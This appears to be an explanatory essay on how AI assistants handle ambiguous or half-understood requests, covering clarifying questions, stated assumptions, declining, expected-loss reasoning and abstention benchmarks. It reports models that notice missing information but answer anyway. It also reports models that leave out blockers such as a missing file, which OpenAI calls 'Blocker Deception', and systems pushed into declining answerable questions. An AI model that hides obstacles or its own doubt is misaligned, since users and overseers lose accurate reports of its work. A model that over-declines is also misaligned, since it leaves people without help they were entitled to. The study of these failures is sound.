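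Later advice leaves more room for questions. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes a sample instruction from OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, under which the assistant should prefer to proceed if a request is "clear enough to attempt". It can ask if, for example, the missing information would "materially change the answer". For coding work with the same model, OpenAI advises developers to specify when the agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

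For the newer GPT-6.2, OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* recommends "reasonable, reversible assumptions" that keep the work moving within the scope of the task, and tells the model to state them. If the developer adds a suitable tool, the model can also send the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. For example, an agent that doesn't know whether a report should show prices in euros or dollars could ask the user and collect the prices while it waits for the answer.

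An agent that never asks can do much worse when the missing information has no obvious default. In a test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a coding agent fixed far more faults when it asked a few well-chosen questions than when it asked none. Being able to adjust later helps little if nobody tells the agent what was wrong.

### If the user overlooks the assumption

The main objection to stated assumptions is that people may not read them. Users skim long replies, and someone who already has an answer may not bother to check the assumptions behind it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who received recommendations without first answering questions often accepted a planted mistake. This shows that people can miss errors in a reply they asked for, but the mistakes were not stated assumptions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often users overlook those. A user who overlooks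 a stated assumption is no better off than with a silent guess, and any resulting mistake may now look like his own fault.

Asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they pay attention either. Participants who had answered questions accepted planted mistakes even more often. OpenAI warns that users may get into the habit of confirming everything if an agent asks them to confirm too many trivial actions.

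It helps to state the assumption first. In the Rochester example, the user sees the words "New York" before he starts on the list of colleges. Likewise, "I'm taking 'it' to mean the paracetamol" should come before the time of the next dose, because a father who sees "six o'clock" may stop reading. The GPT-5 instruction to document assumptions afterwards works less well, since the agent may by then have built a great deal on a wrong assumption. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start and let the user change course while it works.

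The assistant also has to make clear which parts are assumptions. In another example from the October 2025 version of the Spec, a user wants it to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists six points and asks for corrections. It marks the flight preference as an assumption ("I'll assume you prefer non-stop") but not the total budget of $4,000, which the user never mentioned. Someone skimming the list could easily approve that figure. The budget probably matters more than the non-stop flight, so it should come first and be marked as the assistant's guess.

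Finally, the guess should be easy to reverse. OpenAI prefers actions the assistant can undo itself over ones the user would have to undo, and suggests making backups before irreversible steps. In a chat, the user can write back to correct a wrong guess, but only before acting on it. If the father overlooks the word "paracetamol" and gives his daughter the antibiotic at six, a correction comes too late. Asking him a question or giving two clearly labelled times would be safer than stating a single guess.

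## The case for admitting limits or declining

An assistant can admit that it did not understand a request well enough to answer it. The case for doing so is strongest when the user has nothing to add, as with the father's Wolof message. If the assistant asked him a question, he would reply in more Wolof, which it reads badly. Stating an assumption may not help either, because the assistant can state only the assumptions it knows it made. If it missed the phrase about the last dose, it won't mention it in its reply.

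Wrong answers are also hard to spot when they are fluent, for example when a parent is told the wrong dose. People who understand a language poorly usually speak it haltingly, which warns the listener, but a model can misread a question and still reply in polished sentences. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a 32-character code that a computer calculates from a text, and a wrong one looks just like the right one. OpenAI wants the assistant to say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that calculates hashes. OpenAI counts a wrong hash as a violation even if the assistant hedges with "I believe it's", and as a worse one if it doesn't.

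An early admission also leaves the user time to get help elsewhere. If the assistant says immediately that it can't follow the message, the father can call a pharmacist before closing time or find a neighbour who speaks French, rather than spend that time on four confused exchanges.

### Declining and refusing

An assistant that declines a request should give the reason. If it refuses because the request is harmful, it believes it has understood what the user wants, so rewording the request shouldn't change its answer. If it declines because it didn't understand, rewording may be what is needed. "I can't help with that" fits both cases. A father who asks about a children's medicine and gets this reply may conclude that the assistant doesn't discuss children's medicines and give up, even though it would have understood the same question in French.

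Misunderstanding a request can also lead an assistant to refuse it. If the assistant picks out only "child" and "overdose" from a message about how to avoid an overdose, it might treat the request as dangerous.

In one case, OpenAI wants a refusal to look like ignorance. If someone is trying to confirm that certain chemicals make a weapon, an open refusal would confirm it, so the assistant may reply that it is "not aware of any such applications". OpenAI considers such prompts extremely unlikely in normal use.

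### Grades of admission

Suppose the father says in his kitchen recording that his daughter had some paracetamol at noon and asks whether she can have more at four, but the noise of the tap drowns out the number of millilitres. The assistant could admit in several ways that it couldn't hear the number, and some would help him more than others.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the part it did not understand | "I heard that she had paracetamol at noon, but not how many millilitres." |
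| Answer only the part it understood | "Leave at least four hours between doses. I can't work out how much she can still have today, because I didn't catch how much she had at noon." |
| Give a hedged answer | "I think you said five millilitres, but I'm not sure. If it was five, …" |
| Hand over to a person | "I can't work out a safe dose from this recording. A pharmacist can, and will want to know her weight, the strength on the bottle and how much she has had." |
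| Decline outright | "I didn't understand the recording well enough to answer." |

Answering only the understood part works when the parts are independent. OpenAI has a similar rule that an assistant unable to carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest. But a part the assistant missed can change the meaning of what it understood. If it misses "she has a liver disease" in a question about paracetamol, an ordinary answer could hurt her. A missed "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Partial answers are therefore safer when the assistant knows how much it missed, as when a running tap drowns out one number, than when it understood only scattered words of Wolof.

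A hedge can show what the assistant is unsure about. The Spec suggests "I don't know" when the assistant has no leading guess, "I think" when it has one that could easily be wrong, and phrases such as "If I understand what you mean" when the source of the doubt matters. The last is the most useful for a half-understood request because it prompts the user to check the interpretation as well as the facts.

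Handing a request over saves the user more work if the assistant passes on what it did understand, so that the user doesn't have to start again. The user also has to be able to read the assistant's admission that it didn't fully understand. A model that reads Wolof badly may also write it badly, so a developer could have a Wolof speaker write the admission in advance.

### Naming the gap

Many AI products carry a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If all 100 replies carry the same warning, it doesn't help the user choose which ones to check. If the assistant instead flags 15 replies, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, the user can catch 8 mistakes by checking just those 15. This works only if the assistant has some idea which of its answers are doubtful.

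If the assistant names the gap, the user has even less to check. The father would have to check only one number. He can then judge how much the gap matters, which the assistant may be unable to do.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. Users soon stop acting on a warning that appears on every reply, and vague doubt about a particular question is little more useful. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI marks it as a violation to reply that it's "hard to say" and all speculation. The preferred reply gives the reported reason and another possible one, then notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

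### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

The October 2025 version of the Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI ranks declining above any wrong answer but below any right one, even a hedged one. The ranking can't settle how sure the assistant must be before it answers, because the assistant doesn't know beforehand whether its answer will be right, and the ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to hide uncertainty. The assistant should first try to become more certain, by reasoning or by using tools.

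OpenAI's example of a hard mathematics problem shows that how an assistant declines also matters. OpenAI counts both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution as violations. It finds only "minor issues" in a reply where the assistant shows two failed approaches, admits that it couldn't solve the problem and offers to continue. It gives a flawed solution the same mark if the assistant points out the assumption it isn't sure about. The ranking alone would place the flawed solution below no answer, so OpenAI seems to give considerable credit for naming the weak point.

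In August 2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but the company's release notes don't describe its contents.

### How often models admit a gap

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise questions that they can't answer definitely. They gave 20 models, mostly from 2024, more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, mixed with ordinary ones. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

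Two of the benchmark's six categories cover underspecified requests. In one, the question is clear but the accompanying case or passage lacks a necessary fact. The researchers created these items by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, and by removing all the patient information from medical questions. In the other category, the question itself is incomplete, for example because it doesn't specify a country. The remaining categories cover unknown answers, false premises, matters of opinion and information that may be out of date.

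Kirichenko and colleagues left out requests that a model should refuse for safety reasons. They counted a reply as abstention if it acknowledged the problem in any way, including by asking a question, adding a caveat or answering several readings of the request. The score therefore measures roughly how often a model avoided guessing without saying so, which is broader than how often it declined. A small language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of human graders 88% of the time.

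The scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on the medical questions with no patient information. The medical questions were multiple-choice, which may have encouraged the models to pick an answer. Model size made almost no difference. The smallest Llama 3.1 model abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, and a model about 50 times larger abstained on 68%.

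The most surprising result came from comparing two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Right answers | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

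The reasoning versions answered more questions correctly but abstained 24 percentage points less often on average. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training on problems with a checkable right answer biases models towards always producing one. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, so reasoning training may not always reduce abstention this much. Instructing models to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and to admit when there was too little evidence, raised the scores of both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

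Newer open models have the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families on 1,000 questions and warned them that information might be missing. The gap between answering and abstaining was still much larger for the reasoning models than for their ordinary versions, though training that rewards abstention reduced it. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged a small selection of the questions. The people had an easier task because they saw examples first and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then explain their choice.

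The later work also suggests that part of the problem is that models notice when something is wrong but don't say so in the reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued anyway. For example, a model might estimate how many students a typical campus has and calculate with that number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often recognise internally that a problem has no solution without admitting it in the answer.

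Current products also sometimes fail to disclose known problems. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If an agent can't open one of five quarterly reports and summarises the other four without saying so, the summary will look complete. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI treats this as a matter of honesty. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the Spec counts it as lying if the assistant deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding.

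### Declining too much

An assistant that declined every request would never give a wrong answer, and it would score 100% on AbstentionBench's main measure. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the abstentions were appropriate. On most datasets nearly all of them were, so the models tested seldom declined requests they should have answered.

That can change when developers push a system to decline more. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested models with questions on images and documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by cropping a picture or adding a contradiction. The table shows how two models from 2025 scored on the science, engineering and medical questions. The last row is what an assistant that always declines would score.

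| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right on answerable questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5: declined unanswerable ones | GPT-5: right on answerable questions | GPT-5: declined unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61% | 1% | 68% | 5% |
| Model rates its confidence, and the prompt warns of consequences for wrong answers | 57% | 57% | 61% | 42% |
| A second agent can overrule the answer | 38% | 83% | 54% | 62% |
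| Always decline | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the stricter prompt, Claude declined over half of the unanswerable questions and scored only 4 points lower on the answerable ones. Adding a second agent lowered that score by another 19 points. No system that Madhusudhan and colleagues tested exceeded 65% on both measures.

Declining also harms some users more than others. An assistant that declines whenever its confidence is low will tend to decline most in the languages it handles worst, and models can safely answer very little in some African languages. If the assistant declines, a father in Paris can ask the pharmacist on his street, but a Wolof speaker in a village without a pharmacy may have tried the assistant because he had nobody else to ask.

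A user who has nobody else to ask about a medicine dose also has nobody to check a wrong answer with, so guessing is no safer for him. But a bare "I can't answer" is a poor reply when he has no alternatives. The assistant can still tell him the minimum time between doses, explain which numbers on the bottle matter and admit that it didn't follow the rest of his message. If he wants a letter to his landlord instead, a hedged attempt will often be more useful than none, because he can correct it before sending it.

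Developers can check for this problem by measuring how many requests the assistant answers usefully in each language, as well as how many it gets wrong. An overall error rate would hide the problem, because an assistant can lower that rate by answering fewer Wolof speakers.

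## The case for weighing the costs each time

Asking, guessing and declining each work best under different conditions, so an assistant that always responds the same way will often respond wrongly. It could instead estimate how much wasted effort or harm each response would cause the user on average, and choose the one that would cause the least.

The expected loss of a choice is the average loss it would cause, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the user's time and the assistant guesses wrong one time in five, guessing has an expected loss of two minutes. If a question takes the user half a minute to answer and the answer always makes the request clear, asking is better. OpenAI's advice to ask when a wrong assumption would be too serious is an informal version of this comparison.

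### Calendars, receptionists and confidence thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies the idea to LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details itself.

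Horvitz gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, which measures how good the outcome is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of a response is *p* times its utility when they want one, plus (1 − *p*) times its utility when they don't. The utilities in this table are invented.

| LookOut's response | Utility if he wants an appointment | Utility if he doesn't |
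|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0.2 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing if *p* is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.83, and open the calendar if it is above 0.83. The thresholds change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers the utility of opening an unwanted calendar from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for opening it without asking rises to 0.88.

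LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose.

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) extended the method to speech. The system it describes estimated which of Herbert Clark's four levels of understanding had failed, then chose the response with the highest expected utility. In one example, a visitor tells an automated receptionist that he has a friend on the third floor and asks whether he needs to call him, but the speech recogniser garbles this. The system calculates that he most likely wants directions, with a probability of only about a half, and that the most likely problem is that it misheard the words. It therefore says it may not have heard him properly and asks him to repeat the request.

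The best response can also change during a conversation. When a user kept correcting a system that controlled slide presentations, its best response at first was to ask him to confirm its next guess. After the third turn, it was better to troubleshoot. If that failed, the system could only apologise and stop.

Many spoken dialogue systems used a simpler rule. The speech recogniser gave each transcription a confidence score, and the designers set thresholds for that score. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe a four-tier scheme, which the table applies to a caller who wants to travel to Shanghai.

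| Confidence | System's response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reject | "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that." |
| Moderate | Confirm explicitly | "You want to go to Shanghai. Is that correct?" |
| High | Confirm implicitly | "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" |
| Very high | Don't confirm | "When do you want to travel?" |

These tiers correspond closely to declining, asking, stating an assumption and guessing silently. But Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, objected that designers typically set the thresholds by intuition and considered only how sure the system was, ignoring the consequences of a mistake.

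Skantze estimated the costs from 2,007 utterances by 16 people who asked a system for directions in a virtual city. The system used their descriptions of what they could see to work out where they were. He measured cost in syllables, because the total number of syllables in a conversation best predicted how satisfied the user was. With these estimates, his formulas give different thresholds for different phrases.

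| What the system thinks it heard | Reject if the probability of being right is below | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can see a mailbox" | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "I can see a two storey building" | 0.71 | Never | Never | 0.71 |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | Never | 0.96 |

Few places in the city have a mailbox in view, so it is worth checking whether the user really mentioned one. Two-storey buildings are common, so asking about one would add more syllables to the dialogue than it saved. Getting the destination wrong adds more than any other mistake, about 262 syllables, because the system may guide the user all the way to the wrong place.

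### The expected loss of each response

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that only half understands a request. Its losses depend on seven quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the likeliest reading is right
- *L*, the loss from a wrong guess that nobody corrects in time
- *c*, the cost to the user of answering a question
- *q*, the probability that the assistant understands the user's reply
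- *d*, the probability that the user catches a wrong stated assumption
- *s*, the cost of correcting that assumption
- *R*, the loss from declining, such as the time the user needs to do the task himself

A silent guess costs nothing if it is right and *L* if it is wrong, so its expected loss is **(1 − *p*)*L***.

Asking a question always adds a loss of *c*. With probability *q*, the assistant understands the reply and gets the request right. Otherwise it learns nothing and falls back on its guess, which is right with probability *p*. A wrong guess adds a loss of *L*, so the expected loss from asking is **c + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*L***.

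A stated assumption causes no loss if it is right, which has probability *p*. If it is wrong, the user either catches it, with probability *d*, and loses *s*, or misses it and loses *L*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)[*ds* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Declining costs ***R*** whatever the user meant.

A question therefore beats a silent guess when *q*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. Even a quick question wastes time if the assistant won't understand the reply. A stated assumption beats a silent guess whenever the user might catch a mistake and correcting it is less trouble than leaving it. This slightly overrates stated assumptions, because the formula leaves out the time it takes to read them.

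### Three cases

Suppose a user has two old drafts of a report and refers to "the old draft". The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that he means the one from March. Answering a clarifying question would take him half a minute, and doing the task himself would take three minutes, so *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.5 and *R* = 3. These numbers and those below are illustrative.

He first asks the assistant to shorten the old draft. The program keeps earlier versions, so he can undo the change. If the assistant shortens the wrong draft and he doesn't notice, he loses 10 minutes. If it says which draft it chose, he has a 90% chance of noticing a mistake and can correct it in a minute.

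He then asks the assistant to delete the old draft permanently. If it deletes the wrong one, he will need an hour to rewrite that draft. Stating the assumption doesn't help, because he will read it after the draft is gone.

Finally, he makes the same request by phone from a noisy train, where the assistant understands only one reply in five.

| Expected loss in minutes | Shorten the draft (*L* = 10, *q* = 1, *d* = 0.9, *s* = 1) | Delete it (*L* = 60, *q* = 1, *d* = 0) | Delete it, from the train (*L* = 60, *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0) |
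|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Question | 0.5 | **0.5** | 10.1 |
| Stated assumption | **0.38** | 12 | 12 |
| Declining | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The assistant is equally sure of its reading of all three requests, yet the best response to each is different. A rule based only on confidence would treat them alike.

The stated assumption is only slightly better than the question, and only because the user is so likely to catch a mistake. If *d* were below about 0.83, the question would be better. Skantze's users failed to correct 82% of the misunderstandings the system repeated back to them, which makes *d* only 0.18. At that rate, the stated assumption would take 1.7 minutes, while the question would still take only half a minute. Skantze thought many of his users hadn't realised what the repeated fragments were for, so users should catch more mistakes if the assumption is clearly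 worded.

In the formula, the assistant guesses if it can't understand the reply. On the train, it could decline at that point instead. Asking would then take 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9 minutes, slightly less than declining immediately. But this works only if the assistant can tell that it didn't understand.

Harm to a child is hard to measure in minutes. But when a father asks about a dose for his child, *L* is so large that asking him a question he can answer is better than silently guessing what he means, even if the chance of misreading him is small.

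### INTENT-SIM

To use these formulas, an assistant needs some idea of how ambiguous a request is. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, propose a method called INTENT-SIM, in which a language model plays the user as well as the assistant. It works as follows:

1. The model writes one clarifying question about the request.
2. It then writes ten replies that a user might give.
3. A smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
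4. The share of replies in each group serves as an estimate of how likely that meaning is.
5. The program calculates the entropy of these shares, which is a measure of how spread out they are.

One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards she won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated replies say awards and 20% say nominations, the entropy is 0.72 bits. It would be 0 if all the replies agreed, and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings.

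Step 2 is meant to separate ambiguity in the request from gaps in the model's knowledge, because asking the user helps only with ambiguity. A simpler method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the request itself and measures how much they differ, but they may differ for either reason. INTENT-SIM instead measures differences in what the user might mean.

Zhang and Choi then limit how many requests the assistant may ask about. If the limit is 10%, it asks about the 10% with the highest entropy. They tested this on answering factual questions, translating English sentences into French, and inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A separate model, which was given all the possible meanings, wrote the clarifying questions and the user's replies, so the test measured only how well the assistant chose when to ask.

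The 2023 preprint of the paper reports results for GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models, all now old. The table shows how much of the benefit of asking about every request the assistant got by asking about only some. If it chose requests at random, it should get 10% of the benefit with a budget of 10% of requests, and so on.

| Task and model | AUROC | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
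| Factual questions, GPT-3 | 0.63 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Factual questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.57 | 11% | 17% | 37% |
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.51 | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.54 | 14% | 23% | 32% |

The AUROC measures how well entropy identified the requests where a clarification would improve the answer. In four of the six rows, INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC of the four methods tested, but most of its scores were close to chance. Zhang and Choi's own figures contradict their claim that it beat random choice at every budget. For example, it did worse than random at all three budgets when the smaller Llama model answered factual questions.

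Zhang and Choi also found that a clarification helps only if the model can use it. With clarifications, GPT-3 preferred the correct one of two French translations 86% of the time, up from 50%. The smaller Llama chat model fell from 50% to 43%, which they attribute to too little training on languages other than English. In the terms used above, *q* was close to 0 even though the user's reply was clear.

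*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later tested INTENT-SIM on a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model received ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts, and a simulated user answered its questions and corrected its mistakes. The table shows how many conversations contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Factual questions | Database queries | Charts |
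|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| Ask when INTENT-SIM's entropy is above 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| Follow a prompt refined on earlier mistakes | 39% | 45% | 32% |

INTENT-SIM made almost no difference. Telling the model to ask about every ambiguity cut wrong assumptions on factual questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the model then repeated itself almost twice per conversation. The refined prompt did best, but it may do less well elsewhere because Dutta and colleagues developed it on conversations from the same three tests.

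INTENT-SIM is limited because it relies on entropy, which doesn't depend on the stakes. An 80–20 split between awards and nominations has the same entropy as an 80–20 split between two medicines. The method helps estimate *p* but leaves out *L*, and the budget of questions only roughly substitutes for *c*.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that considers the stakes when deciding whether to ask a question. The agent has a language model estimate how likely each possible user intent is, then predict how the user would answer each candidate question and how that answer would change the estimates. The agent uses these results to calculate how much each question would improve its final decision, then subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive.

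In one test, the agent could earn 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for diagnosing a disease. The penalty per question was the same for both, but the agent kept asking about the disease when another question about the animal was no longer worth the penalty. Across all tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it did worse when the penalty was high. With 0.05 points deducted per question, it scored 5.0, against 3.7 for the best alternative. With 0.20 points deducted, it scored −1.0, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0.

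### If the numbers are themselves guesses

One objection is that nobody knows *p* or the costs, so the calculation may only make a guess look precise. Suppose the assistant about to delete a draft is 99.5% sure which one the user means, but is right only 80% of the time when it is this sure. It will delete the draft without asking because it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 minutes, less than the half minute a question would take, when the true expected loss is 12 minutes.

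One reply is that fixed policies rest on guesses too. An assistant that always asks behaves as though questions took little time or effort and replies were easy to understand, whether or not anyone has checked. Horvitz makes a similar point about thresholds, which imply a judgement about the drawbacks of each option even if the designer never wrote one down. If the estimates are explicit, people can at least criticise and correct them.

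Rough numbers are also often good enough. When the user wants to delete a draft and the assistant can understand his reply, asking is best for any *L* above 2.5 minutes, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether rewriting the draft would take 20 minutes or three hours. Asking also remains best for any *p* up to about 0.99. When he wants to shorten the draft, the choice between asking and stating an assumption depends more on the exact numbers, but the two differ by only about seven seconds.

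Users can decide for themselves how much some outcomes matter. LookOut let them rate how good or bad each outcome was, or choose the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Someone in a hurry could rate being asked a question as worse.

Developers can also estimate costs from records of past conversations, as Skantze did. In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) estimated the relative costs of misunderstanding callers and of wrongly rejecting what callers said to a system that booked conference rooms. They used the estimates to set a separate rejection threshold for each stage of the conversation.

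In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that learns a question's value by trying it out. They let an agent talk to a simulated user, then continued the conversation from the same point several times with a particular question and several times without it. The difference in average results is the question's value to that agent. They trained a small model to predict this difference, and the agent asks when the prediction is positive. It can learn, for instance, not to ask which airline the user prefers when both available flights are with the same one.

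On a travel-planning test, the agent scored 64%, compared with 49% for a method adapted from Dong and colleagues and 28% for INTENT-SIM. But a developer can't rerun a conversation with a real person in this way, and the results account for the user's time only where the test sets a penalty for using it.

These replies are more convincing for the costs than for *p*. A developer can measure what a wrong booking usually costs and use that figure for thousands of requests, but the assistant must estimate *p* anew for each request, using the same understanding that may have failed. Dong and colleagues found that their models' estimates were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where a mistake was meant to count ten times as much. If an assistant hears "fifty" when the father said "fifteen" and no other reading occurs to it, it will set *p* close to 1 and calculate that guessing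 without asking carries almost no risk.

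## Do models notice what they have not understood?

Unless an assistant asks for clarification every time, it needs to notice when it may have misunderstood a request. Until it does, it can't state an assumption, admit a gap in its understanding or judge whether a question is worth the user's time.

Most tests of this ability use ambiguous questions in a language the model knows well, because researchers can list the possible readings in advance. These tests can show whether an assistant notices that "it" could refer to either of two medicines, but they show less about misunderstandings such as a misheard number.

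### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer 1,000 questions and, separately, to read a definition of ambiguity and judge whether each question was ambiguous. The questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that Min and colleagues released in 2020. AmbigQA labels 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

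Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when they had to judge whether they were ambiguous, but no model asked for clarification on more than 5% when it had to answer them. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
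|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing, but the models knew less than the first column suggests. GPT-4o also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification every time it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about 725 of the 1,000 questions, including 263 clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones, so its requests don't show that it noticed any ambiguity.

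There is still a gap between how models judge questions and how they respond to them. GPT-4o called most of the questions ambiguous, then answered nearly all of them without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie suspect that training also contributes, and that models may learn not to express uncertainty because doing so is not rewarded.

The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%, and GPT-4o stopped asking altogether. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages mainly as a sign that the question is answerable. That may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also got somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. With the passages, it called 62% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones ambiguous, a gap of 27 points, up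 from 18 without them.

Models that notice an ambiguity can still misidentify its cause. Compared with people, they too often attributed it to a name that several people or things share, and too rarely to a question's unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" An assistant that misidentifies the cause is likely to ask the wrong clarifying question.

Some of AmbigQA's labels are doubtful too. Tang and colleagues found that it labels "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" ambiguous because annotators had rewritten it for several different years. Most people would call that question clear, and a model would be over-asking if it asked which year the user meant. Su and Cardie's figures therefore probably overstate how often the models should have asked, though not by nearly enough to justify asking rates close to zero.

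### Newer models

Models newer than Su and Cardie's ask more questions, particularly when their instructions remind them to. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, that each took several searches to solve. Each task's description was ambiguous or contained a factual error at one to three points, and a simulated user had a clue that would resolve each problem.

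They scored how well the models noticed these points with F1, which falls when a model misses an ambiguity or asks needlessly. A perfect score is 100%. Without a warning about possible ambiguity, GPT-5.4 scored 45%, Claude Opus 4.7 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. Ten of the models also did the tasks with a prompt that included this warning, and their average score rose from 45% to 65%. So, much like the older models, they had some ability to notice ambiguity that they didn't use without the warning. The share of tasks they solved rose less, from 29% to 34%.

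The models often kept searching when they should have asked. At the ambiguous points, those that searched repeatedly and then guessed were right 52% of the time, slightly less than those that guessed at once (57%). Tao and colleagues infer that a model which keeps searching has often already seen several candidates and is unsure which is right, but does not ask. Models that searched and then asked were right 93% of the time, although asking was very likely to work because the simulated user always had the deciding clue.

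Models often noticed factual errors in a request more easily than ambiguous names or criteria. A false statement contradicts what the search finds, but when a name or criterion has two plausible meanings, each looks fine by itself.

Noticing the ambiguity and asking about it may still not be enough. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about company accounts. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" could mean $46.75 billion for the whole company in 2023 or $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. When the models asked for clarification, they named the right kind of ambiguity more than 80% of the time, but none gave the intended answer to more than 44% of the test questions. GPT-5 answered 20% correctly when it had to find out the intended meaning itself, and 95% when the researchers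 told it.

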